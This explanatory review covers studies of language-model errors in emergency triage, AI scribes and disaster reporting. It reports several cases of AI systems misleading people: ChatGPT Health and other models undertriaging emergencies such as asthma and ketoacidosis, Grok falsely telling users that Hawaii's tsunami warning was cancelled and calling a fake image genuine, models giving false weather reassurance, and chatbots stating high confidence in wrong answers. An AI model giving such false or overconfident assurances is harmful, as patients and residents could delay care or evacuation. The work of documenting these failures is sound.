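*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* (Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which many emergency departments use to sort patients. Level 1 patients need immediate life-saving treatment, and level 2 patients are at high risk. Stable patients are level 3 if they will need several hospital resources, such as blood tests or scans, level 4 if they will need one, and level 5 if they will need none. Tests of chatbots for the public use simpler scales, from staying at home to going to hospital.

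Undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and overtriage means rating them as more urgent. Undertriage can delay life-saving treatment, while overtriage mostly wastes time and money, so the threshold for escalating a case should be low.

An AI triage tool can fail in three ways. It can invent or misread a finding, such as recording a fever that the patient doesn't have. It can get every finding right but give one of them too little weight. Or it can give good advice that the patient misunderstands or ignores. Only an invented or misread finding is a hallucination in the strict sense, but any of these failures can keep a seriously ill person at home. Comparing the tool's text with the patient's record would catch the false fever, but not an underweighted finding or a misunderstanding.

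### ChatGPT Health and the asthma patient

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began the test they report in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as laboratory results. Each of the resulting 60 cases had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the patient passed on someone else's opinion, such as a friend's view that the symptoms were nothing serious. The test produced 960 responses.

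The tool had to choose one of four levels:

- A: stay at home and keep an eye on the symptoms
- B: arrange a medical appointment in the next few weeks
- C: get medical care within 24 to 48 hours
- D: leave for an emergency department now

Three doctors set the correct levels using clinical guidelines. They accepted a single level for half of the vignettes and either of two neighbouring levels for the rest. When only one level was correct, ChatGPT Health chose it in 93.0% of B cases and 76.9% of C cases, but only 35.2% of A cases and 48.4% of D cases.

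The tool undertriaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), always to level C. But those 64 responses came from just four vignettes about two conditions: an asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes in which acid builds up in the blood. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta) and found no undertriage in 128 responses. Combining the two sets lowers the rate to 17%. Neither figure measures the share of real emergencies the tool would miss, because the researchers chose the mix of cases.

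The asthma patient was a 36-year-old man who had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. In one version, his blood carbon dioxide was slightly above normal. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast enough to push this level below normal, so even a small rise can mean they are tiring. ChatGPT Health described the result as "an early sign you're not ventilating well". It then wrote that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and that he was "still speaking in full sentences", and recommended care within 24 to 48 hours.

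The error is mainly in how the model weighed the evidence. It interpreted the result correctly, so an editor checking each statement against the record would have found nothing wrong. It also required proof, when even a small chance of respiratory failure justifies a trip to hospital. A model's explanation isn't always a true account of how it reached its answer, but the patient would have read this one and might well have found it reassuring.

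In some of the ketoacidosis errors, the model correctly identified "mild" or "early" ketoacidosis but recommended care outside hospital. Ramaswamy and his co-authors think it may have confused the condition with ordinary high blood sugar.

Giving the tool measurements reduced overtriage of patients who could stay at home from 95.3% to 34.4%, but did not reduce undertriage of emergencies. Undertriage was 46.9% without measurements and 56.2% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Irrelevant laboratory results may also have affected a safety banner that directs people to a crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the tool was given only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when normal laboratory results were added.

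Other people's opinions had a smaller effect on the recommendations than the paper's abstract suggests. In borderline cases, the share of recommendations that shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when such an opinion was added. The abstract says that most shifts were towards less urgent care, but the majority was narrow (21 of 40). Nearly all the shifted recommendations were still acceptable.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the test did not reflect how people actually use ChatGPT, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). The company argued that the tool is meant for conversations in which users add information in response to follow-up questions, DHInsights reports. The test prompt required a single choice from A to D.

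### How the form of the answer changes the result

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same 60 vignettes, using one of the 16 variants of each. They presented each case in the original wording or in the style of a patient's message, and asked for a letter or an ordinary written answer. Two language models then converted the written answers into letters.

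| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Undertriage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

Overall accuracy changed little, but undertriage of the emergencies varied threefold. The judges had scored all the free-text answers that counted as undertriage as C, "within 24 to 48 hours". In the ketoacidosis case without measurements, for example, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. This advice was more urgent than C, but the scale has nothing between C and "now", and the judges were told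 to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it.

Whether such advice is a failure is partly a medical question. A doctor who reviewed two of the free-text answers to the emergency vignettes considered them safe and agreed that C was appropriate. The doctor also disagreed with the original study that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department, the level three doctors had settled on. One reviewer isn't enough to overturn their judgment, but the disagreement shows that the "correct" answer was open to dispute.

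The replication supports part of the original finding. When the asthma case included only symptoms, the six models recommended less than immediate emergency care in 35 of 42 answers across the four formats. But when the case included the carbon dioxide result and the models received the original prompt, all six recommended the emergency department every time. ChatGPT Health had done so in only 3 of 16 responses. It ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, a small model, which may explain the difference. Not every current model therefore discounts the carbon dioxide result, at least when it has to answer by choosing a letter.

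Fraile Navarro and his co-authors overstate their findings when they say that the advice itself stays the same across formats. Each format produced a new answer, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. They also didn't test ChatGPT Health, so their results can't show that its answers were safe.

Models can also score better when they answer in free text. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to choose a lettered option and in all 25 when it could write freely. Two Claude models answered correctly all 25 times in each format.

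Ramaswamy and his co-authors showed that a publicly available product could give dangerous advice about two serious conditions. They didn't establish how often this happens in real conversations, and the product has changed since. In July 2026, OpenAI announced a space in ChatGPT for sharing medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026).

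In a third test, reported in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026), GPT-4o mini undertriaged practically every urgent case. It usually recommended self-care for a sudden severe headache. But the prompts told the model to behave as a layperson, not a clinician, so the result may reflect that role more than the advice a patient would receive.

About 37% of the free-text answers in the replication included a question for the patient that nobody answered. A fair test of a chatbot would have to let the conversation continue.

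### When real people use the advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read one or two of ten medical scenarios as though they were the patient. Some could talk to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Everyone then chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

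When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. As with the asthma patient, they were worse at judging urgency, and chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time.

People using the models did much worse than the models did alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group was better at naming conditions and about as good at choosing the level of care.

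Part of the problem was that users gave the chatbot incomplete information. This was how 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read began, and users supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 91% to 99% when they had the whole scenario.

More information was lost between the chatbot's answer and the user's, only partly because users misunderstood good advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct, so users had to pick the right one from a list that was mostly wrong. The models could also be inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

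The journal's *Publisher Correction* (2026) fixed the axis labels on one chart, which had "80" where "40" should have been. The correction doesn't affect any of these results.

Two important limits of the trial are that its participants weren't actually ill and that they used models from 2024. A current model would probably do better alone, but it's unclear how much that would help its users. Testing it with simulated patients wouldn't answer that question. When Bean and his co-authors replaced the participants with a language model, the simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult.

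### Comparisons in emergency departments and with newer models

Hospital records allow much larger tests. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, compared seven models with the ESI levels that doctors had given 39,375 patients at a Greek university hospital. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ_w = 1 − Σ(i − j)² O_ij / Σ(i − j)² E_ij

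Here O_ij is the share of patients the doctor rated level i and the model rated level j, and E_ij is the share expected if the two sets of ratings were unrelated. A two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

DeepSeek scored 0.467, Gemini 2.5 scored 0.465 and GPT-5 Instant only 0.176. The paper lists Claude Sonnet 4's score as 0.467 in the abstract but 0.402 in the results. The lower score is probably right, because a later comparison in the paper found that DeepSeek agreed with the doctors significantly more than Claude did.

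The models generally rated patients as more urgent than the doctors had, so undertriage is not the more common error in every setting. They were also better at deciding which part of the hospital should see a patient than at recognising who was in immediate danger. On a measure that accounts for missed patients and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, Claude scored 0.87 for ophthalmology and 0.19 for the shock room, which takes critically ill patients.

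The study can't show who was right when a model and a doctor disagreed, because nobody tracked the patients' outcomes. The doctors could also examine the patients, while the models had only the written record.

Albalawi and her co-authors found that GPT-5.2's undertriage fell by 79.7% when they added a conversation between the nurse and the patient to the records of 1,000 emergency patients. But GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations from instructions that included the correct ESI level and described how a patient at that level would behave, such as being barely responsive at level 1. The conversations may therefore have revealed the correct level to GPT-5.2.

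In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three chatbots for the most recent study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026). A third of the questions described emergencies. The chatbots answered in ordinary text, and two respiratory doctors rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

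| Chatbot | Undertriage, all questions | Undertriage, emergencies | Correct or acceptable level, emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% | 72% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% | 62% |

The two emergency columns add up to less than 100%, and the missing 8% to 16% can't be overtriage because nothing ranks above an emergency on this scale. Those answers may not have made the level of care clear. If so, they were also failures, and the undertriage figures understate the failure rate in emergencies.

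These rates are well below 52%, but the cases and scoring were different, so they don't prove that chatbots improved between January and July. Newer chatbots still miss some emergencies, and they can give the same person different advice on different days. When the researchers repeated each question in a new conversation, Grok's answers were clinically consistent 84.7% of the time and ChatGPT's 94.0%.

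A chatbot's stated confidence does little to help identify triage errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested the chatbots on 112 vignettes and found 23 cases in which a chatbot rated an emergency as less urgent than it was. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 of those answers, and in 95.6% of their answers overall.

### Triage tools already in use

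Tests with written cases can't measure how many patients come to harm. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of triage tools that real patients had used. Only four studies met the review's criteria. All the tools in them followed fixed rules or decision trees, and none was based on a language model.

Undertriage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, though the studies defined it differently. According to the review, no study reported a serious adverse event attributable to the tools, but the review's own table lists adverse events as "not assessed" in all four studies. The best direct evidence comes from a Finnish study in which researchers individually reviewed 21 critical assessments and found no case where the tool had compromised a patient's safety.

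The four studies were also too small to detect rare harm. They recruited 7,043 people in total, but the review's combined comparison with a nurse's or doctor's decision included only 1,303. Even if researchers had followed all 1,303 and found no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 430, or more than 2,000 people per million users.

### Invented findings and false details in the question

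The best models seem to be inventing facts less often. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that help patients, found that made-up phone numbers, doctors' names and appointment confirmations came mostly from weaker open models and were largely absent from the leading ones. Triage quality still varied substantially. This suggests that better models may stop inventing facts before they can judge urgency reliably.

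Images may be an exception. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* reported that models invented findings in 74.4% of 2,520 assessments of medical images. The rate was 81.4% when the models were given only the image and 67.4% when they were also given patient information. The models included Gemini 2.0, which is now old, so the rates are probably out of date.

A model can also accept a false detail that someone else introduced. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes an experiment in which Omar and colleagues added one made-up element to otherwise sound medical cases and collected 5,400 outputs from six models. With ordinary prompts, the models repeated the false element or elaborated on it in 50% to 82.7% of outputs. A prompt designed to prevent these errors reduced but didn't eliminate them.

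Repeating a made-up detail doesn't necessarily change the treatment. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, a September 2026 audit of five models, counted only errors that could matter clinically. These appeared in 26.7% of answers when the question contained a made-up detail and 1.8% when it didn't. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because one type of error, accepting a made-up detail, could occur only when the question contained one. The models did about as badly when the detail was buried in an ordinary question (24.8%) as when the question was an obvious trap (29.0%). All the questions were about orthodontics, so the rates may not apply to emergency care.

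In an emergency department, a false detail could come from a bad transcript, another patient's record or the patient. *MedDialBench* (2026) includes a simulated patient with neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction that causes fever, rigid muscles and confusion. The patient invented a pounding headache and neck pain, and four of the five models diagnosed meningitis. Many doctors would also suspect meningitis after hearing those symptoms. The diagnosis was consistent with the patient's false account, just as the summary about the wrong bridge was consistent with a resident's post.

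### Errors in clinical notes and summaries

Hospitals increasingly use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, and judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. At that rate, a 30-sentence note would have about an 18% chance of containing at least one serious hallucination if errors were independent, and less if they tend to occur together. The study's rates combine results from 18 experimental set-ups, so a well-designed product could do better than the average.

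A smaller study found a similar proportion of serious errors. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 hallucinations in summaries at a Japanese hospital, 10 of them serious. Six of the 19 were outright inventions, and five of those were serious.

*One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes already in use and gives examples of how small the errors can be:

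- A patient recalled a result of about 7.7% on a test of long-term blood sugar, and the note recorded 7.0%.
- A grandmother's breast cancer became the mother's.
- A patient with inflamed knees appeared in the note as denying any swelling or redness.
- A doctor said that sudden weight gain would require urgent contact, and the note told the patient to book a routine appointment.

The mistake about weight gain is itself a triage error. The doctor gave the right advice, but a patient who later relied on the note could wait too long to seek care.

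Stranger errors are easier to catch. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account of an AI scribe in a Dutch clinic, describes how the scribe turned the heart drug nebivolol into "geen lol", Dutch for "no fun", in a patient's note. No cardiologist would act on that. The same scribe once added "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient described their history of cancer. That error is much more plausible, and a clinician could easily miss it in a quick review.

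Omissions may do more harm than invented details. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a test in which 29 doctors judged whether possible actions in 100 real-world types of consultation would help or harm the patient. According to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), AI treatment recommendations in that test could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Summaries can also leave things out. In the Dutch hospital where Mehri and colleagues compared AI and doctors' summaries, 6.8% of summaries received low scores for completeness.

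AI summaries of emergency transfer calls can mislead the next doctor. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (Wrenn, Behrens et al., 2026) evaluated GPT-4o's summaries of 31 phone calls about patients with suspected heart attacks. Doctors listened to the recordings and gave the summaries an average of 4.6 out of 5. They gave 4.4 for freedom from hallucination, which may be too low because they also marked down reasonable inferences. Two summaries put events in the wrong order, and seven inferred times that the callers hadn't mentioned.

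The most worrying errors involved drugs. Several times, the doctor on the phone said a drug was being considered or was ready to give, and the summary listed it as given. If that drug was a blood thinner, the receiving doctor might not give it, believing the patient had already had a dose. Someone would probably notice a wrong blood pressure at the next measurement, but an examination won't necessarily show whether a patient has received a drug. The receiving doctor would have to check the medication record or call the first hospital, and has little reason to do either when the summary looks complete.

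## Errors in AI information for disaster response

Emergency managers mostly work from evidence other people collect. Residents post and call, crews send field messages, and drones or satellites photograph the area. A person or a model then condenses this evidence into a situation report, a public warning or advice on where to send a team.

Evidence about a disaster is often less reliable than a hospital record. Claims in early reports are often fragmented, exaggerated or contradictory, according to *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (2026). Much of the evidence is also missing. *DisasterInsight* (2026), which tests AI reports on satellite images, separates buildings with no damage label from those labelled undamaged. A report that treated unlabelled buildings as undamaged could make a street that nobody had surveyed look safe.

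A model that fills in a missing town or county from memory could also easily choose the wrong one, because place names can be misleading or shared. Carlisle Bridge, for example, is in Lancaster, more than 90 km from the city of Carlisle, and Idaho has two areas called Camas Prairie. Information can also become outdated within hours, since a road that was open at 6 a.m. may be under water by 9 a.m.

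### The CrisisFACTS task

CrisisFACTS is a public benchmark that imitates the daily work of summarising a disaster. *Where did you get that?* (2025) describes it as a good model of the work of an analyst at FEMA, the US disaster agency, during a fire or flood. Buntain, Horne and colleagues describe the benchmark's second and final edition, which covers 18 disasters, in *CrisisFACTS 2023*.

For each day of a disaster, a system receives sentence-length items from Twitter, Reddit, Facebook and online news, along with a list of things responders want to know. It has to produce a ranked list of important new developments, either by copying items or by writing its own.

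The organisers take the top 32 entries from each system, merge those that are nearly identical and send the result to assessors at the US standards agency, NIST. The assessors use four labels:

- useful: clearly helps to fill in the standard US form for reporting an incident's status
- poor: might be useful but is confusing or lacks a critical detail
- redundant: repeats something earlier in the same day's summary
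- lagged: repeats something from a previous day's summary

A useful fact scores 1, a redundant one 0.5, and poor and lagged ones 0. The organisers then calculate two scores for each system:

redundancy = total score of the facts the system found ÷ number of facts it found

comprehensiveness = total score of the facts it found ÷ number of facts from all systems that score above 0

Confusingly, a higher redundancy score means less repetition. Suppose a system finds ten useful facts, four redundant ones and six lagged ones. Its total score is 12, so its redundancy is 12/20, or 0.6. If all the systems together found 80 facts that score above 0, its comprehensiveness is 12/80, or 0.15. The best system in 2023 used GPT-3.5 and averaged 0.54 for redundancy and 0.18 for comprehensiveness. The organisers suspect that the comprehensiveness score is low partly because they failed to merge many entries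 that gave the same fact in different words.

The labels show how quickly news becomes old. On the third day of the Beirut explosion data, 154 of the assessors' 300 labels were "lagged". A lagged fact can still be true, but a report of yesterday's road closure, repeated without a date, may send an ambulance on a detour around a road that has reopened.

None of the four labels marks a statement as false. The assessors judged whether a statement would help someone fill in the form, so they could have marked a resident's post about the wrong bridge as useful. A high CrisisFACTS score is therefore evidence that a system selects relevant news, but not that the news is true.

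### Situation reports that look complete

AI situation reports can cover the right topics but lack most of the official numbers. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 261 AI reports on five disasters with 121 reports by the UN and other humanitarian organisations. Two DeepSeek models wrote the AI reports, using at most 400 English-language tweets from a single day for each report.

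Other models then judged how fully each report covered 15 kinds of information, such as casualties, shelter and access. For Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, the best group of AI reports scored about as high as the professional reports. One judge gave the AI reports 0.827 out of 1 and the professional reports 0.821, while a second gave the professional reports the higher score, 0.845 to 0.819.

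For the three disasters with the most data, the AI reports contained only 5% to 11% of the figures in official reports from the same day. For figures on deaths, injuries and missing people, the share ranged from 13% to 52%.

The models do not seem to have invented many figures. Between 85% and 90% of the numbers in their reports also appeared in that day's tweets, and a manual check confirmed 24 of 25 such matches. Most official figures were missing from the tweets. Exact matching found 14% to 20% of them, but when Kumar checked 25 of these matches, only four referred to the same thing. The matching also missed some official figures that were in the tweets. Correcting for both kinds of error gives an estimate of about 11%, although the samples are small.

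The problem is mostly that the AI reports faithfully summarised weak evidence. A better model could not have recovered numbers that nobody had tweeted. Only about 15% of the AI reports' figures appeared in the official report for the same day. The rest may be correct, but a manager would have to confirm them elsewhere. The AI reports were also less likely to give their date and the organisation responsible, which a manager needs to judge how far to trust them.

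Standard text scores would not reveal these gaps. BERTScore tended to be lower for reports that covered more of the 15 topics, with correlations of −0.43 to −0.47, but a current competition for AI situation reports uses it for half of its ranking.

Better sources can help reduce errors. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri, 2025) describes a system that was given 1,117 documents about 13 crises, mainly from humanitarian organisations and established news outlets. The system groups related passages, generates questions about them and answers each one with citations. Citation precision and recall were both above 76%, so up to about a quarter of citations may not have supported the statements they accompanied. The system used GPT-4o, so a newer model might do better.

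### Answers to emergency questions

Irrelevant material can cause a model to answer wrongly even when it also has the right evidence. *DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 3,000 questions about disasters under three conditions: with no documents, with the passage that contained the answer, and with that passage plus four plausible but unhelpful ones. Performance fell sharply with the unhelpful passages added. Even the strongest models tested did worse, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are no longer the leading models. The test was easier than a real emergency in one respect, because the mixed passages always included the right one.

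A model without access to an official warning may give people false reassurance. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, tested this after a preparedness assistant wrongly stated there were no alerts in Tucson, Arizona, during a flash flood warning. The study recorded real US weather alerts in October 2026 and replayed them to Claude Sonnet 4.6, varying the information and instructions the model received.

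| What the model received | False reassurance during an alert | Some alarm when there was no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts and the assistant's full instructions | 0% | 0% |
| Alerts and neutral instructions | 0% | 87.5% |
| No alerts, neutral instructions | 37.7% | 96.9% |
| No alerts, told to admit that it could not see them | 44.9% | 100% |

Without the alerts, the model described conditions as calm or wrote that there was no immediate threat, though it never explicitly denied that an alert existed. A resident could easily take such answers to mean that they could stay put. Telling the model to disclose that it lacked the alerts did not help, and it did so in only 12 of 69 answers.

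Access to the alerts fixed the false reassurance but not the false alarms. The full instructions included a sentence telling the model not to invent urgency when there was no alert, and a follow-up test showed that this sentence explained part of the difference. People could learn to ignore an assistant that raises the alarm on most quiet days.

Fadurudeen built the assistant and labelled all the answers alone. The first labelling marked 9.1% of the full system's answers as falsely reassuring, but this fell to zero under more detailed categories written afterwards. That change is too small to explain the gap of nearly 38 points, but it makes the exact zero less certain. None of the alerts were at the highest severity, and the computer recording them was asleep 77% of the time, so it probably missed many short warnings.

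The study also found that ten apparent tsunami warnings in an early version of the data were test messages. The assistant did not filter them out, so it could have passed on a drill as a real emergency.

### Reading damage from satellite images

Naming the place in a satellite image can change what an AI model reports about the image. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on pairs of images from 43 disasters. Each pair showed the same area before the disaster, with every building intact, and afterwards, with damaged buildings. The researchers asked the models whether each image showed disaster damage, and sometimes added a sentence that named a place but mentioned no disaster.

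| Place named | Intact images reported as damaged | Damaged images reported as damaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The real place | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| A place not known for disasters | 2.5% | 54.5% |

The real name made the models more likely to report damage in images of both damaged and undamaged sites, so they became no better at telling the two apart. If 100 of 1,000 sites were damaged, the models would find about four more damaged sites with the name added, but would also raise about 47 more false alarms.

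Some of this is defensible, because collapsed buildings are more likely after an earthquake. But the manager already knows about the earthquake and is asking what the image shows. If the model's answer also reflects the earthquake, the manager counts the same information twice.

The effect seems to come from what models have learned about past disasters. The researchers also tested images from four disasters in 2025 and 2026, using only models that did not recognise them. In the open-weight models, whose internal parameters are public, naming the place and date did not lead to more false alarms. When the request named a place not known for disasters, the models missed more of the real damage, so they could overlook damage in a town that has never been in the news.

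Naming the place increased false alarms by 5.6 percentage points when the models had no earlier image for comparison and by 16.9 points when they had one, even though the earlier image let them see what had changed. Adding the date of the disaster to the place name raised false alarms on the intact images to 21.6%. This test was a little unfair because the researchers attached the disaster's date to images taken before it, but the date also increased false alarms on images of undamaged areas taken afterwards.

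In a simulated rescue, AI models had to send one team to either an intact site or a damaged one. They chose the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when it had the disaster's name and the damaged site had an unfamiliar name than when the names were swapped. No human analyst checked the decisions, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real team would go to the wrong place.

Leaving out the place name doesn't fully solve the problem, because models can guess where an image was taken. Among images with no visible damage from countries without recent major conflict, open-weight models reported damage in 19.3% of cases when they guessed a conflict-affected country and 6.9% when they did not. Telling models to rely only on the image reduced the effect of naming the place and date from 14.5 to 3.3 points, but it also lowered detection of real damage by 21.3 points. Even when the request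 included the true share of damaged buildings, naming the place and date still raised the false alarm rate by 6.6 points.

A specialised system may be a better choice for counting damaged buildings. In *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery*, Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2026) built one called SIREN, which finds each building and road and classifies its condition. An ordinary program then does the counting. Across images from 15 disasters, SIREN's average error in counting destroyed homes was 0.366 per pair of images, compared with 0.493 for Claude Opus 5.5. The size of these errors is hard to interpret without knowing how many destroyed homes a typical image contains.

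SIREN was also much faster. It would take about 1.6 minutes to answer eight questions about an area of 100 square kilometres, compared with about 1.5 hours for Claude and 4 hours for GPT-6.1 Sol. An agency could presumably reduce those times by sending many requests at once. More important for catching errors, an analyst can see which buildings SIREN counted and recheck them. SIREN's developers ran the comparison themselves. They also wrote the counting programs by hand, so they have not shown that the system can interpret a manager's question correctly.

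### A false all-clear and a map of invented towns

At 1:25 p.m. Hawaii time on 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula (Businger, 2025). By 2:43 p.m., the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had issued a warning for all of Hawaii. Grok, the chatbot on the social media site X, then told users that the centre had cancelled the warning at 3:23 p.m. and that "Hawaii is safe", according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025). But the warning stayed in force until after 10:30 p.m., and the waves did not arrive until the evening.

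Grok also correctly told another user that evacuations were under way, so the answer depended on when or how people asked. Users reported similar mistakes in Google's AI summaries. Google replied that its search results update quickly and that it was now showing a dedicated alert. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) also describes AI-generated videos of enormous waves that drew millions of views.

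A false cancellation is especially dangerous because it looks like the message people are waiting for. The tsunami did no major damage, and none of these accounts mentions anyone who stayed or returned because of Grok's answer, but the same mistake could have killed people if the waves had been larger.

The US National Weather Service's map of invented Idaho towns was much less dangerous, since the forecast was for moderate winds. But the mistake came from an official source, which people have more reason to trust than a chatbot. The agency told Mellen that it had corrected the map quickly, but the post appeared on a Saturday and stayed up until Monday, the day the Washington Post asked about it. By then, the wind forecast was of little use. In November 2025, another local office had posted a graphic with misspelled place names and the logo of Google's Gemini, though the agency did not confirm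 that it had used AI in that case.

### The fake photograph of Carlisle Bridge

In early December 2025, a false picture stopped trains in England, although no hallucination was involved. After a magnitude 3.3 earthquake, a photograph that appeared to show serious damage to Carlisle Bridge spread on social media. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's rail infrastructure, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. The closure delayed 32 services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025).

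Network Rail needed a second source because comparing a model's description with the photograph would not have exposed the fake. In a written parliamentary answer, *Railways* (Hendy, 2025), the UK rail minister said Network Rail treated the image like an unconfirmed call from the public. Its procedure is to slow or stop trains and send staff to inspect, while also checking drivers' reports, cameras and sensors.

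Stopping the trains was sensible even though the picture was fake. If, for illustration, sending a train onto a broken bridge is 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay, stopping trains is worthwhile when the chance of damage is above about 0.1%. After an earthquake, the chance that an unverified photograph shows real damage could easily be higher than that.

AI tools can also wrongly confirm that fake images are real. After an attack on a train near Huntingdon in November 2025, Grok wrote in replies to users that an AI-generated image of an injured man "appears to be a genuine photo". An AI summary in Google Lens described the same image as a still from a BBC report. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025) documents both answers. An emergency manager who asked a chatbot whether the bridge photograph was real could have received a similar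 false confirmation.

### Speed against accuracy

No published study appears to link a hallucination to a measured change in the outcome of a disaster, such as a delayed rescue or a death. The closest evidence is the simulated dispatch experiment by Chen and colleagues. The delays on Carlisle Bridge resulted from a fake photograph rather than a hallucination. Harm from hallucinations could also go unnoticed, because it would be hard to establish later which sentence in a report had led a crew to the wrong road.

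The benefits of AI summaries are also mostly unmeasured, but agencies have clear reasons to want them. Situation reports take a lot of staff time, and Decostanzi and colleagues cite findings that the intended readers of many UN reports seldom read them. Mapping damage by hand from satellite images takes hours or days.

Speed can make a report more accurate when facts change quickly. Suppose road conditions change at a steady rate, so that half of all road reports are out of date after six hours. If a team takes three hours to write a perfect report, about 29% of its road information will be wrong when it arrives. If an AI model drafted the report in ten minutes, only about 2% would be out of date. Even if the model also got 5% of the roads wrong, about 93% of its information would be right, compared with 71% for the slower report.

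However, readers can allow for old information more easily than for invented information. Someone who sees that a report describes the roads at 6 a.m. knows to check again at 9, but has no reason to suspect an invented closure. Readers can't allow for a report's age if it doesn't give a time, and the AI reports that Kumar tested were worse at giving times than the professional ones.

Translation could give responders evidence they would otherwise miss. Kumar's AI reports on Cyclone Idai used only English tweets, although the storm hit Mozambique, where the official language is Portuguese. But a translation can change a place name, and *REBEAL* found that automatic translation scores often fail to detect swapped names. Keeping the original spelling beside the translated one would let a dispatcher check both against a map before sending a crew.

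## Tying each statement to a source

Grounded generation cites the evidence for each claim so that readers can check it. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and then writes its answer from them.

### From question to cited answer

Suppose an emergency manager asks whether an ambulance can reach the campsite by road. A typical system works in six steps:

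1. It turns the question into search queries, such as "campsite bridge status".
2. It searches a collection of documents. In the most common set-up, which *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes, the system has already cut the documents into chunks and represented each chunk as a list of numbers. It looks for chunks whose numbers are close to those of the query.
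3. It selects the best passages and gives them to the model.
4. The model writes an answer.
5. The system attaches citations to the claims.
6. A checker, often another model, judges whether each cited passage supports its claim. Some systems skip this step.

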